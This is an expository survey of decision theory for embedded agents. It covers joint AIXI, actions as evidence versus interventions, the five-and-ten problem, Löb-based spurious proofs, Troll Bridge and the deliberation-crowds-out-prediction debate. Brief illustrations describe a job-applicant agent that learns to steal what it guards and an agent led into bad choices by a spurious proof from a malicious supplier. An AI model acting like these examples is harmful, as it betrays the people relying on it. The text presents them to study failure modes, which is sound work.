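Hoang also proved that in some problems, an agent can't expect itself to choose well. In one such problem, the agent has to pick one of n opaque boxes. A predictor knows the agent's data and starting beliefs, so it can calculate the probability the agent gives to picking each box. The predictor puts a reward in the first box to which the agent gives a probability of 1/n or less. There must be such a box because the probabilities sum to 1.

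The agent knows all this, so it can work out which box has the reward. But the setup ensures that it gives itself at most a 1/n chance of picking that box. It therefore expects to miss the reward with probability at least 1 − 1/n, or at least 90% with ten boxes. If it became confident of picking the right box, the predictor would have put the reward in a different one.

Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee the best choice in every problem. But the theorem is about what the agent expects rather than what it does. An agent that worked out where the reward was could take it. It would then have been wrong to think this so unlikely, and if it corrected that belief before the next round, the reward would move.

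The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI's framework doesn't allow such a predictor. An environment ν(e || a) has no input for the action's probability, so the expected reward can't depend on how likely AIXI thought it was to take the action. An embedded agent can face such a predictor, because somebody else in its world could study how it works and set the rewards accordingly.

Learning from experience doesn't necessarily help. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on environments where rewards depend on the agent's policy. In these environments, agents that learn the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that still looks best once the agent is following it.

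For example, suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem every day. It one-boxes on 95% of days and two-boxes on the rest to explore. The predictor knows the policy but not which days are which, so it fills the box every day. The agent finds that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it starts to two-box on most days. The predictor then leaves the box empty. Two-boxing now pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing, so the agent keeps two-boxing. Its estimates were accurate under both policies, but it now earns about $999,000 less per day than at the start.

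## Joint AIXI: one distribution over actions and percepts

Everitt and colleagues give their agents a model in which hidden facts influence what the agent does. AIXI's mixture ξ^AI cannot represent that influence, but Solomonoff's universal distribution ξ_U can, because it covers every kind of sequence, including those in which actions and percepts alternate. The most direct way to embed AIXI in its world is therefore to apply ξ_U to the whole history and predict each percept by conditioning on the action before it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They report that researchers usually assumed it would fail, though apparently nobody had proved this or examined it in detail.

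### How an action moves the weights

Each hypothesis ν_i now gives probabilities to whole histories, so it covers both what the agent does and how the world responds. Write h for the history before step t. Joint AIXI's prediction is

ξ_U(e_t | h a_t) = ξ_U(h a_t e_t) / ξ_U(h a_t).

The denominator includes the probability of the action, which ξ^AI never did. It can't be zero, because some program prints any given finite history. Writing out the numerator as a sum over hypotheses gives

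ξ_U(e_t | h a_t) = Σ_i w_i(h a_t) ν_i(e_t | h a_t), with w_i(h a_t) = w_i ν_i(h a_t) / ξ_U(h a_t).

The factor ν_i(h a_t) includes the probabilities the hypothesis assigns to each past action and to the action the agent is now considering. A hypothesis therefore gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts percepts no better than other hypotheses do.

Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. Hypothesis A gives action 1 a probability of 0.9, and hypothesis B gives it 0.1. When the agent considers action 1, the weight of A becomes

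(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Now add some rewards. Action 1 pays 1 with probability 0.75 under A and 0.25 under B, and action 0 pays 0.6 under both. An agent that cares only about the next reward would then choose as follows:

| | Weight on A when considering action 1 | Expected reward for action 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions as inputs (ξ^AI) | 0.5 | 0.5 | action 0 |
| Actions as evidence (joint AIXI) | 0.9 | 0.7 | action 1 |

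So far the agent has only considered an action. If it considers action 0 instead, it gives A a weight of 0.1.

Joint AIXI is therefore an action-evidential agent, and Wyeth and Hutter call its rule somewhat short-sighted because it ignores the later actions the agent plans. Hutter's 2005 book gives an alternative meant to account for planned actions in advance, but Wyeth and Hutter say it breaks the chronological condition.

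The shift in the example depends on a link between how the agent acts and how the world works. Suppose we break it by allowing all four combinations of the two behaviors and the two worlds, each with weight 1/4. Action 1 then raises the weight of the behavior that makes it more likely, but the weight of each world stays at 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter show that, in general, if the weight of every combination is the weight of the policy times the weight of the environment, the percept predictions reduce to those of ξ^AI, up to a constant factor in the probabilities. ξ_U doesn't require this independence, since one short program can produce both the actions and the percepts.

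Joint AIXI can also learn to predict its own actions, which AIXI can't. In the radioactive room, where four out of five "clean" commands came out as "smash", ξ_U would come to assign a smash a probability of about 0.8. But joint AIXI would still plan to clean, because it plans with the same alternation of maximums and averages as AIXI and so values the room by the best action available there.

### Fooled by one's own choices

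Treating actions as evidence can go wrong in very simple cases. *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 paper by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, including Hutter, describes one. There are two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize, and a program learns a joint distribution from watching the expert. The program then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is.

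The program imitates the expert by drawing an action from its model, which gives each box a probability of 1/2. Suppose it picks box 1. In its model, someone who opens box 1 always finds the prize there, so if the program conditions on its choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. If it treats its choice as an intervention instead, the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 1/2, which is correct.

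The program can't get this answer from the table of probabilities alone. The same table would apply if opening a box caused the prize to be in it, but then the right prediction after an intervention would be that the prize is certain to be in the opened box.

Percepts would correct this mistake as soon as the program found a frog. They may not correct mistakes fast enough when the program chooses repeatedly. A second example has five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that each pay out 25% of the time. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Ortega and colleagues ran the imitating program six times for twenty rounds each, treating its past actions as evidence in three runs and as interventions in the other three.

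With actions as evidence, the program settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these it pulled machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. Compare the hypothesis that machine 3 is best with the hypothesis that machine 1, which it never tried, is best:

- Each win multiplies the odds for machine 3 by 3, and each loss divides them by 3. Five wins and fourteen losses leave odds of 1 to 19,683.
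- Each pull of machine 3 multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6 if actions count as evidence. Nineteen pulls multiply them by about 600 trillion.

Together these give odds of about 31 billion to 1 in favor of machine 3. Even a losing pull doubled the odds, because 6 × 1/3 = 2. In all three runs with interventions, the program was mostly pulling the best machine by the end.

The same thing can happen when a language model continues a conversation that contains its own earlier sentences. *Shaking the foundations* opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps returning to its claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu, even though the customer keeps correcting it. The error is small when observations reveal the hidden facts anyway.

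### Why learning guarantees need a model of the agent

The slot-machine program has only a few hypotheses, all of which assume that an expert is making the choices. ξ_U also includes hypotheses in which the agent almost always pulls machine 3 and that machine rarely pays. These predict both the pulls and the losses, so they would eventually outweigh the expert hypotheses. More generally, if some hypothesis with positive weight describes how the whole history arises, including the actions, then Solomonoff's guarantee covers that history and therefore the percepts.

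Joint AIXI can't rely on this. It chooses its actions by maximizing expected reward under ξ_U, and there is no reason to think that any hypothesis in ξ_U can reproduce those choices. AIXI's policy is outside its class for a similar reason, but AIXI doesn't have to predict its policy. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume nothing about where the actions come from and analyze the worst case, as if an adversary had picked them.

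To see how the usual proof fails, consider an environment whose reward equals the last action, 0 or 1. In ξ^AI, the hypothesis that percepts copy actions always predicts correctly, so if its initial weight is w, Solomonoff's bound limits the total error to ln(1/w), whatever the agent does. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that AIXI's model is the kind for which they obtained a constant bound for labels that follow inputs.

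In ξ_U, a hypothesis that includes the copying rule must also predict the actions. If it does no better than chance, it gives n actions a probability of 2^−n, and the bound on the total error becomes ln(1/w) + n ln 2. That allows an error of about 0.69 on every percept. A hypothesis with a worse rule for percepts can gain weight by predicting the actions better.

### A pattern the mixture can fail to learn

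*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* showed that ξ_U can fail to learn that every even bit copies the one before it, so the errors can occur, which a larger bound alone doesn't prove. The proof uses programs that stop producing output to construct a sequence on which ξ_U fails. Wyeth and Hutter apply this result to joint AIXI by treating the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts.

For a given number n, a program starts with an empty string z and computes rising estimates that approach ξ_U from below. Whenever the estimate for z followed by 0 or by 1 exceeds 2^−n, the program adds the *other* bit to z. Each addition excludes a continuation with more than 2^−n of the total probability, so there are fewer than 2^n additions. After the last one, neither continuation of z has a probability above 2^−n.

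But z is fairly probable, because a short program can carry out this procedure and print z as it goes. The program only has to specify n, so its weight is at least about 1/n². Given z, the probability that anything follows is then at most about 2n² × 2^−n, up to a constant factor. For n = 30, that is about 2 in a million. The mixture puts almost all its probability on the sequence being over, because the program that printed z keeps running but never prints another bit.

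Joining many such strings, with n growing quickly, gives an infinite sequence in which this keeps happening. If its bits are used as actions and each percept copies the action before it, a program that printed z and then stalled becomes one that prints an action and stalls before the percept. ξ_U therefore keeps assigning at least some fixed positive probability to no percept coming.

As a result, joint AIXI's probability for the whole run of percepts, given the actions, goes to zero, while the probability under ξ^AI stays above a positive constant. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that no constant multiple of joint AIXI's model is always at least as large as ξ^AI. They conjecture that no constant multiple of ξ^AI is always at least as large as joint AIXI's model either, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions.

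The failure is limited. The probability of the correct percept stays above a positive constant, and *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* notes that the mixture can still be used to pick the right bit. If missing probability is read as death, as Martin and colleagues read it, joint AIXI would know how its world works but keep expecting that it might be about to die. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also think the failure occurs for some universal semimeasures but not all.

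Joint AIXI may also never choose such actions. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. The history is then an endless sequence of ones, which a very short program can print. Solomonoff's guarantee therefore applies, and joint AIXI predicts its rewards well. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of the bad, uncomputable sequences in a reasonable environment.

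### What normalizing repairs

Rescaling, or normalizing, the probabilities restored convergence on copied bits, and it also helps joint AIXI's model. The normalized version is

ξ̂_U(x | h) = ξ_U(x | h) / Σ_y ξ_U(y | h).

With this change, Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's model learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, as long as the percepts never stop. The probability the model assigns to the correct percept converges to 1 for any sequence of actions, including one an adversary picks.

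The proof again comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. It bounds the total weight of the programs that match the history so far and then break the pattern at the next bit. If a computable rule gives the right bit, one can detect the first violation and stop the program there. These programs can then have at most about as much total weight as the programs that print exactly this string and halt. As the history grows, that weight becomes a vanishing share of the weight of all programs that print the history. The last step relied on an unpublished result by other mathematicians. Bauwens and Kuznetsov couldn't find a public version, and gave a new proof for a slightly narrower class of patterns, along with rates of convergence.

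Those rates show that the repair is weak. For a pattern that a k-bit program can check, the sum of the squared errors is finite, but its bound grows exponentially with k. Nobody knows whether a much smaller bound holds. The sum of the unsquared errors can be infinite, though it grows slowly. For some action sequences it reaches about log N / log log N at infinitely many lengths N, and it never grows much faster than (log N)². With ξ^AI, the total error is finite, and its bound grows only in proportion to k.

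An infinite sum of prediction errors matters to an agent that plans far ahead. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine someone who watches the sun rise every day and receives daily messages from a black box with no known connection to the sun. For certain messages, this person becomes ever more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet assigns zero probability to it rising every day forever. If the agent's actions take the place of the messages, the agent could trust its model for the next step while expecting the model to fail eventually.

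No computable process, even a random one, has any chance of producing such messages. That would protect an agent with a computable policy, but Joint AIXI's policy is not known to be computable, so the result doesn't show that Joint AIXI is protected.

The case of random environments is also unresolved. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* listed it as an open problem in 2011, and the 2026 results of Bauwens and Kuznetsov cover only deterministic patterns. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive theorem extends to random environments. No existing proof for joint AIXI with arbitrary actions covers even a slot machine that pays out 75% of the time. Meulemans and colleagues read joint AIXI as showing how this approach fails, not as a proposed solution.

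### Letting only percepts count

A second mixture in Wyeth and Hutter's paper keeps the joint hypotheses but changes how they gain weight:

ξ^env(U)(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) = Σ_i w_i Π_k ν_i(e_k | h_k a_k),

where h_k is the history before step k. The product leaves out the probabilities of the actions. In the example with hypotheses A and B, taking action 1 leaves both at 0.5, and only the reward that follows can move them. In the slot-machine run, the odds for machine 3 would be 1 to 19,683.

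This restores the guarantee that joint AIXI lost. Combining ξ^AI with any policy in the class, such as tossing a coin at every step, gives a joint hypothesis with exactly the same percept predictions as ξ^AI. The second mixture gives every such hypothesis positive weight, so it learns whatever ξ^AI learns, up to a constant, no matter who chooses the actions.

The mixture doesn't get rid of evidential reasoning, though, because ξ_U is also one of its hypotheses. In a smaller example, let hypothesis C be that a coin toss at the start selected either A or B. C is a single hypothesis, and conditioning on action 1 inside it makes A 90% likely, so C predicts an average reward of 0.7. If A, B and C have equal weight, the second mixture expects (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.57, from action 1 and chooses action 0.

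If the agent did keep taking action 1 and received a reward only a quarter of the time, C would become deluded in the same way as the slot-machine program. It would assign a probability close to 0.75 to a reward, and it would lose weight relative to B because of its bad predictions. Wyeth and Hutter describe the mixture as giving some weight to both decision theories while judging them by causal standards.

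ξ_U gives every finite history a positive probability, but its individual hypotheses may not. If a hypothesis assigns probability zero to the agent ever taking action 1, its prediction for what follows action 1 is 0/0. Wyeth and Hutter state that converting a hypothesis to an environment requires positive probabilities. They also suspect that the converted hypotheses can fall outside the lower semicomputable class, which would make the second mixture harder to approximate than ξ^AI.

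### An agent that imitates

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) avoids the 0/0 by defining each hypothesis as a set of one-step rules that give probabilities for the next symbol after every finite history, including histories to which the hypothesis assigns probability zero. The rules must also be lower semicomputable, so the class is smaller than the one behind ξ_U. Weights again change only with percepts, because Ortega treats an agent's own actions as interventions, not evidence.

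At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and takes the action that hypothesis predicts. It has no reward to maximize, though rewards can appear among the percepts like any other feedback.

This creates a new difficulty. Suppose a teacher writes "2 + 2 = 4, 3 + 5 = 8, 6 + 1 =" and leaves the last answer to a pupil. One hypothesis is that the correct sum always comes next. Another is that the teacher writes correct sums and the pupil always writes 0. Both fit everything the teacher has written. The pupil's own answers don't count as evidence, so no evidence would ever favor one hypothesis over the other, and the pupil's behavior would depend on the hypotheses' starting weights.

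Ortega's solution is to make the pupil predict each answer before finding out who will write it. A biased coin decides whether that is the teacher or the pupil. If the teacher writes the answer, the pupil treats it as evidence. Otherwise, the pupil uses the same prediction to write the answer, which is judged against what the teacher would have written there.

Let ρ be the probability that the pupil writes a given answer, and let w be the starting weight of the hypothesis that matches the teacher. If the right answer is always definite, the expected number of wrong answers over all time is at most

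ρ/(1 − ρ) × ln(1/w).

For w = 2^−100 and a fair coin, the bound is about 69. If the pupil writes nine answers out of ten, it is about 624. The proof first uses Solomonoff's argument to bound the total error on the answers the teacher writes. Then, because the coin flip doesn't depend on what the answer will be, the total error on the pupil's turns is, on average, ρ/(1 − ρ) times the total on the teacher's.

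The guarantee fails if the teacher demonstrates only the easy sums, or if something on the page reveals whose turn it is. Ortega also says that the theorem guarantees neither the highest reward nor safety. If the teacher would have written something harmful, the pupil learns to write it too.

This agent mostly avoids the question of what would have happened otherwise. AIXI has to compare the results of every option, including those it rejects, whereas Ortega's agent needs predictions only for the actions it takes, so that it can learn from their results. It does have a different counterfactual, about what the world would have done in the agent's place, but it can learn the answer because the world sometimes does act in its place. If the agent imitates someone who compares options, the imitated program makes the comparison and needs a source of action counterfactuals.

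### What each rule gives up

Updating only on percepts protects an agent from false beliefs about why it acts, but it also keeps the agent from learning true ones. In the kitten example, half of all agents have the parasite, and 80% of those that pet the kitten have it. Suppose an agent has just petted a kitten, can buy a cure for 6, and would lose 10 if it fell ill. If it treats its action as evidence, it expects to lose 8 without the cure, so it buys the cure. If it updates only on percepts, it still puts the probability of infection at 0.5 and expects to lose 5, so it doesn't buy the cure. Agents that skip the cure after petting the kitten lose 8 on average instead of 6.

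A camera wouldn't help the second agent, because it already knows that it petted the kitten and every hypothesis predicts the picture. It would help if the agent felt the urge to pet the kitten as a percept before it acted.

The causal rule that Everitt and colleagues define intervenes on the action under consideration but treats past actions as evidence. An agent following this rule would buy the cure. It would also have believed in machine 3, because the odds of 31 billion to 1 came almost entirely from past pulls.

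The two cases differ in whether the model is right about how the action came about. The parasite does influence whether agents pet kittens, as the model assumes. The slot-machine program's model assumes that the actions come from an expert who knows which machine is best, but the program chooses them without that information. Past actions are good evidence when the agent's hypotheses include a correct account of how it chooses, and joint AIXI isn't guaranteed to have one. Researchers have tried to provide such an account using reflective oracles, which let agents in a class include members of that class, themselves among them, in their hypotheses.

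## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that can predict its own choice

Joint AIXI had trouble because it might have no correct hypothesis about how it chooses. Giving an agent a complete and correct description of itself causes a different problem, which shows up even in easy choices. Suppose a $5 bill and a $10 bill are on a table, and an agent may take one of them. The agent knows how the world works and knows its own source code. It cares only about money, so it should take the $10.

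Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how hard it is to write down a reasoner that reliably takes a ten-dollar bill over a five. Once the agent can work out which bill it will take, it can't reliably use conditional probability or logical proof to determine what would happen if it took the other one.

### When the agent is sure what it will do

Standard Bayesian theory assumes that an agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. What a program outputs on a given input is a logical truth, so an agent that knows its source code and its input is certain of what it will do. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it can't calculate the expected payoff of taking the $10 by conditioning, because that requires dividing by P($10) = 0.

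A programmer might tell the agent to skip any option whose value is undefined and pick the best of the rest. If the agent is certain it will take the $5, it then skips the $10 and takes the $5, as it predicted. If it is certain it will take the $10, it skips the $5 instead. Under this rule, the agent's prediction comes true either way, and it has no reason to prefer the $10.

### A valid proof that the $10 is worth nothing

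An agent can avoid the division by looking for proofs instead. Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes a model of this kind that Vladimir Slepnev proposed in 2011. An agent A lives in a universe U that is deterministic and fully known to it, and it searches for proofs of statements of the form

A() = a → U() = u,

which means "if the agent takes action a, the universe returns utility u". The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs by coding them as numbers.

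In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the universe simply returns the value of the bill the agent takes. The agent's program is:

- Search through all proofs up to some great length for one showing that the $5 leads to utility x, that the $10 leads to utility y, and that x is greater than y.
- If the search finds such a proof, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This is surprising because the $5 is worth less than the $10, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10 by default.

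The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". If the system can prove that a proof of P would imply P, then it can prove P itself:

□(□P → P) → □P.

According to the theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because the principle sounds like something a sensible system should accept for every P.

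Löb's argument uses a self-referential sentence L, "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. We assumed that a proof of P implies P, so P holds. So if L is provable, then P. This is what L states, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0". The agent's mistake goes as follows:

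1. Suppose P is provable and the search is long enough to reach the proof.
2. The agent finds this proof, or finds another one that favors the $5 first. Either way, it takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is also true.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the source code of the agent and the universe, so the system can prove this.
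6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

(Strictly speaking, an agent with a limited search needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and the general problem spurious counterfactuals. The name is slightly misleading, because every step is valid and the conclusion is true. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense, and so is "if it takes the $10, it gets a million". The mistake is to treat such a statement as a prediction of what would have happened. Searching longer doesn't help, because the search still includes the same proof.

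Checking the proof doesn't help either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent, inspired by updateless decision theory (UDT), that receives a proof from outside and acts on it if every step is valid. A malicious supplier can make the agent choose badly by giving it a spurious proof that passes the check. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem first. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) considers it for agents that take an action only after proving that it achieves their goal.

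### The default action and the order of proofs

The agent in this example needs a proof to take the $5 but not to take the $10. It can easily prove that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 10, but its program doesn't use that proof, because it looks only for proofs that favor the $5. If the two bills swapped roles, the agent would look for proofs favoring the $10, find the obvious one and take the $10. But to set the default this way, a designer would have to know which option was better.

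A fairer program would look for any proof of what both options pay and then take the better one. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. Demski and Garrabrant note that if it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because a very short proof shows that each bill pays its face value.

That works only because the universe is so simple. Suppose instead that a long calculation determines the value of the second bill, and the result is $10. A proof that works out this value has to follow the calculation to the end, but a spurious proof can skip it, because it only needs to show about the second bill that the agent doesn't take it. The spurious proof may then be shorter, in which case the agent takes the $5.

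### Adding uncertainty

One reply is that no real agent can be certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. Everitt and colleagues, and Hoang, gave reasons like this for assigning every action a positive probability. Demski and Garrabrant answer that the spurious proof often still works. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

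(Probabilities do help with a related problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion, but they credit Stuart Armstrong with noting that it doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically.)

An agent that is uncertain about its own choice can still have unreasonable conditional probabilities, as with the agent that almost never petted kittens. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences.

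Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10. A cosmic ray damages the agent on one trip in a million. A damaged agent goes left or right with equal probability and then does things that reduce its payoff by 1,000. A healthy agent always goes left. Every right turn therefore comes from a damaged agent, so the expected value given a right turn is 10 − 1,000 = −990. The agent keeps going left, which keeps its prediction about right turns accurate.

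In the kitten example, the parasite made infected agents more likely to pet the kitten. Here, the agent's own policy makes a right turn a sign of damage. If a healthy agent went right on just 1% of trips, only about one right turn in 20,000 would come from a damaged agent, and the expected value of turning right would be about 9.95.

People can also have absurd ideas about actions they never take. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone who knows they will take the $10 may think they would "have to be blind" to take the $5. This does no harm, because the person still takes the better bill. The agent on the path, however, makes its absurd prediction about the better option, so it never tries that option.

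### Exploring at random

The 1% figure suggests having the agent explore at random with a small probability ε, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. As with the slot machines, this can correct false beliefs about untaken actions if similar games come up often enough.

The agent mustn't be able to predict when it will explore. If it could prove that it wouldn't explore today, it could again prove that it wouldn't take the $10, and the spurious proof might return. It could also treat exploration days as a separate case and never apply what it learned on them to ordinary days. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent too sure of its next action should take a different one.

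Even then, the data cover only cases where the agent acts unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Suppose the job pays $100 a day and the objects the agent would guard would sell for $500. If the agent steals only at random, on one day in a thousand, the interviewer may not be able to predict the theft, or may see no point in punishing a rare accident.

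The agent then records $600 on days when it steals and $100 on other days. If it concludes that it should steal every day, the interviewer will see this in its code and won't hire it. The agent that played Newcomb's problem every day made the same mistake when it learned from its random two-boxing.

The Troll Bridge puzzle is the hard case for all these repairs. An agent can cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a formal example of this kind. The agent gets 5 for not crossing. Crossing gives 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing gives 10. Suppose there were a proof that crossing gives 0. If the agent crossed anyway, there would also have to be a proof that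 crossing gives 10. Together, the two would prove that it doesn't cross, although it does, so arithmetic would be inconsistent and crossing really would give 0. A proof that crossing gives 0 would therefore imply that it does, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The agent's refusal to cross is understandable, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But it also concludes that crossing would have gone badly, as if its choice could make arithmetic inconsistent. In a version with probabilities, the agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would reduce its reward only slightly. Rules that force it to try unlikely actions don't help, because the troll can count following such a rule, or experimenting at random, as another bad reason to cross.

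### Learning the counterfactuals directly

Another approach is to train part of the agent to answer the counterfactual question. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* does this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proved or refuted them. The inductor works like a market in which programs called traders bet on statements, the prices serve as probabilities, and traders that bet well gain influence.

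In Benson-Tilsen's scheme, each trader receives a possible action as input and bets on what would be true if the agent took it. The market therefore produces separate probabilities for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The scheme then scores the traders on their predictions for that action.

This gives the traders a reason to be accurate about the actions the agent takes, but not about the others. Suppose the most influential traders correctly predict that the $5 pays 5 and wrongly predict that the $10 pays nothing. The agent takes the $5, and those traders never lose money for being wrong about the $10. Benson-Tilsen thinks the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals, and offers it only as a baseline. Like AIXI, the scheme treats actions as inputs, and it has the same problem at the locked door.

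Another design uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. With this oracle, the agent can have a correct probability distribution over its whole problem, including its own behavior. Each round has a hidden state that affects the payoffs. In each round, the agent also explores with a small probability ε, meaning that a random action replaces its choice. The agent sees a symbol that encodes both the hidden state and whether it is about to explore. It can tell from the symbol whether it will explore, but it doesn't know which symbols encode the same hidden state.

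If the agent sees a symbol that means "no exploration", it may be certain that it won't take the $10, which recreates the problem of dividing by zero. To avoid this, it matches symbols that might share a hidden state, choosing the matching that gives the highest expected utility across all rounds. It uses the current symbol to infer the hidden state, then forgets the symbol, so it no longer knows that it isn't about to explore. Every action now has a positive probability, and the agent can condition on taking the $10 by using the rounds in which it might explore.

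The agent provably gets the highest expected utility possible with that amount of exploration. When it isn't exploring, its estimate for the action it takes is accurate. If no utility exceeds U_max, the error is below 4√ε × U_max with probability at least 1 − √ε. With ε = 0.0001, the error is below 4% of U_max with probability at least 99%.

The agent chooses well, but the bound doesn't cover the actions the agent rejects. The agent also starts with the correct distribution, so it doesn't have to learn how its world works. If the set-up included Troll Bridge, the agent would still refuse to cross.

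### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

All these agents have beliefs about what they are about to do. Levi argued that an agent shouldn't have such beliefs while it is still deciding, a view he called "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1, which would rule out being certain of taking the $5. The strong thesis is that it gives its options no probabilities at all, which would also rule out the tiny probability of going right.

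Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, defends the strong thesis. He argues that probabilities for acts have no role in a decision, because the agent picks whichever act it likes most, however likely that act is. Decision theorists measure probabilities through bets, such as a bet on rain, but he argues that this doesn't work for the agent's own acts, because whether it takes the bet depends on how much it would gain rather than on how likely it thinks the act is.

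Rabinowicz illustrates this with an agent that would do A instead of B for a gain of more than 4. Suppose it can pay 10 for a bet that returns 15 if it does A. The gain is 5, so it should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and returns 6 has the same odds but a gain of only 2, so the agent should refuse it. The odds therefore don't measure a probability for A. Rabinowicz objects that this assumes the agent is certain to do A once it has taken the first bet, and the weak thesis rules out such certainty.

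Levi (2007) argues differently in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, and someone offers it a bet that pays S if it chooses a. It can take the bet and choose a, so it should be willing to pay any price up to S. If its betting rate equals its probability for choosing a, it is certain that it will choose a. By the weak thesis, b is then not an option. The same reasoning removes every inferior option, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

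Rabinowicz replies that being willing to both choose *a* and take the bet doesn't imply being willing to take the bet on its own. A driver behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls both the choice and the bet, so it doesn't doubt that it will choose *a*. If it does doubt this, it is predicting its choice rather than making it.

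Levi's conclusion is weaker than his title suggests. He thinks that probabilities for one's own acts are useless in deliberation if they can't guide bets, not that they are incoherent. He also allows an agent to predict what it will choose on other occasions.

Joyce defends assigning probabilities to one's own acts. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes him as saying that bets on one's own acts show only that these probabilities are "difficult to measure". Joyce thinks an agent needs beliefs about its decisions to understand how they cause its actions. These beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. As an option looks better, the agent becomes more confident that it will choose that option, and this growing confidence is itself evidence that it will.

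Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), also rejects the thesis. He answers the arguments from betting and from Levi's worry about empty principles, and suggests many possible uses for the probabilities people assign to their own choices while deliberating. He adds that if deliberation did remove these probabilities, people's probabilities would have gaps whenever they made a decision, causing problems for the usual formula for conditional probability, among other things.

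Liu and Price think much of the disagreement is about words. Joyce treats an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, while his opponents keep intentions and beliefs separate. Joyce agrees with Levi that an act's probability must not affect its expected utility, and he thinks a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do.

The agents that take the $5 break this shared rule. One can't evaluate taking the $10 because it gives that action zero probability, and the other can prove that it won't take the $10 and so concludes that the $10 is worthless. Following the rule may not require them to give up all knowledge of themselves. Rabinowicz describes a reading of the thesis that might suit a machine better, in which one part of the mind predicts the choice and another part makes it without using the prediction. The part that chooses would still need another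 way to work out what taking the $10 would bring.

### Why AIXI doesn't have this problem

Spohn's preferred decision model, which he takes from Peter Fishburn, has a separate probability distribution over consequences for each act and no probabilities for the acts themselves. AIXI's environments have the same form, so its formalism in effect matches Levi and Spohn's view that an agent should not assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between.

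Spohn notes that a model without probabilities for acts can't have unconditional probabilities for anything that depends on those acts. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if you press a button and 0.1 if you don't. If you also assign probability 0.5 to the lamp lighting, you must assign probability 0.5 to pressing the button. AIXI avoids such implied action probabilities too, because it predicts percepts only given specified actions.

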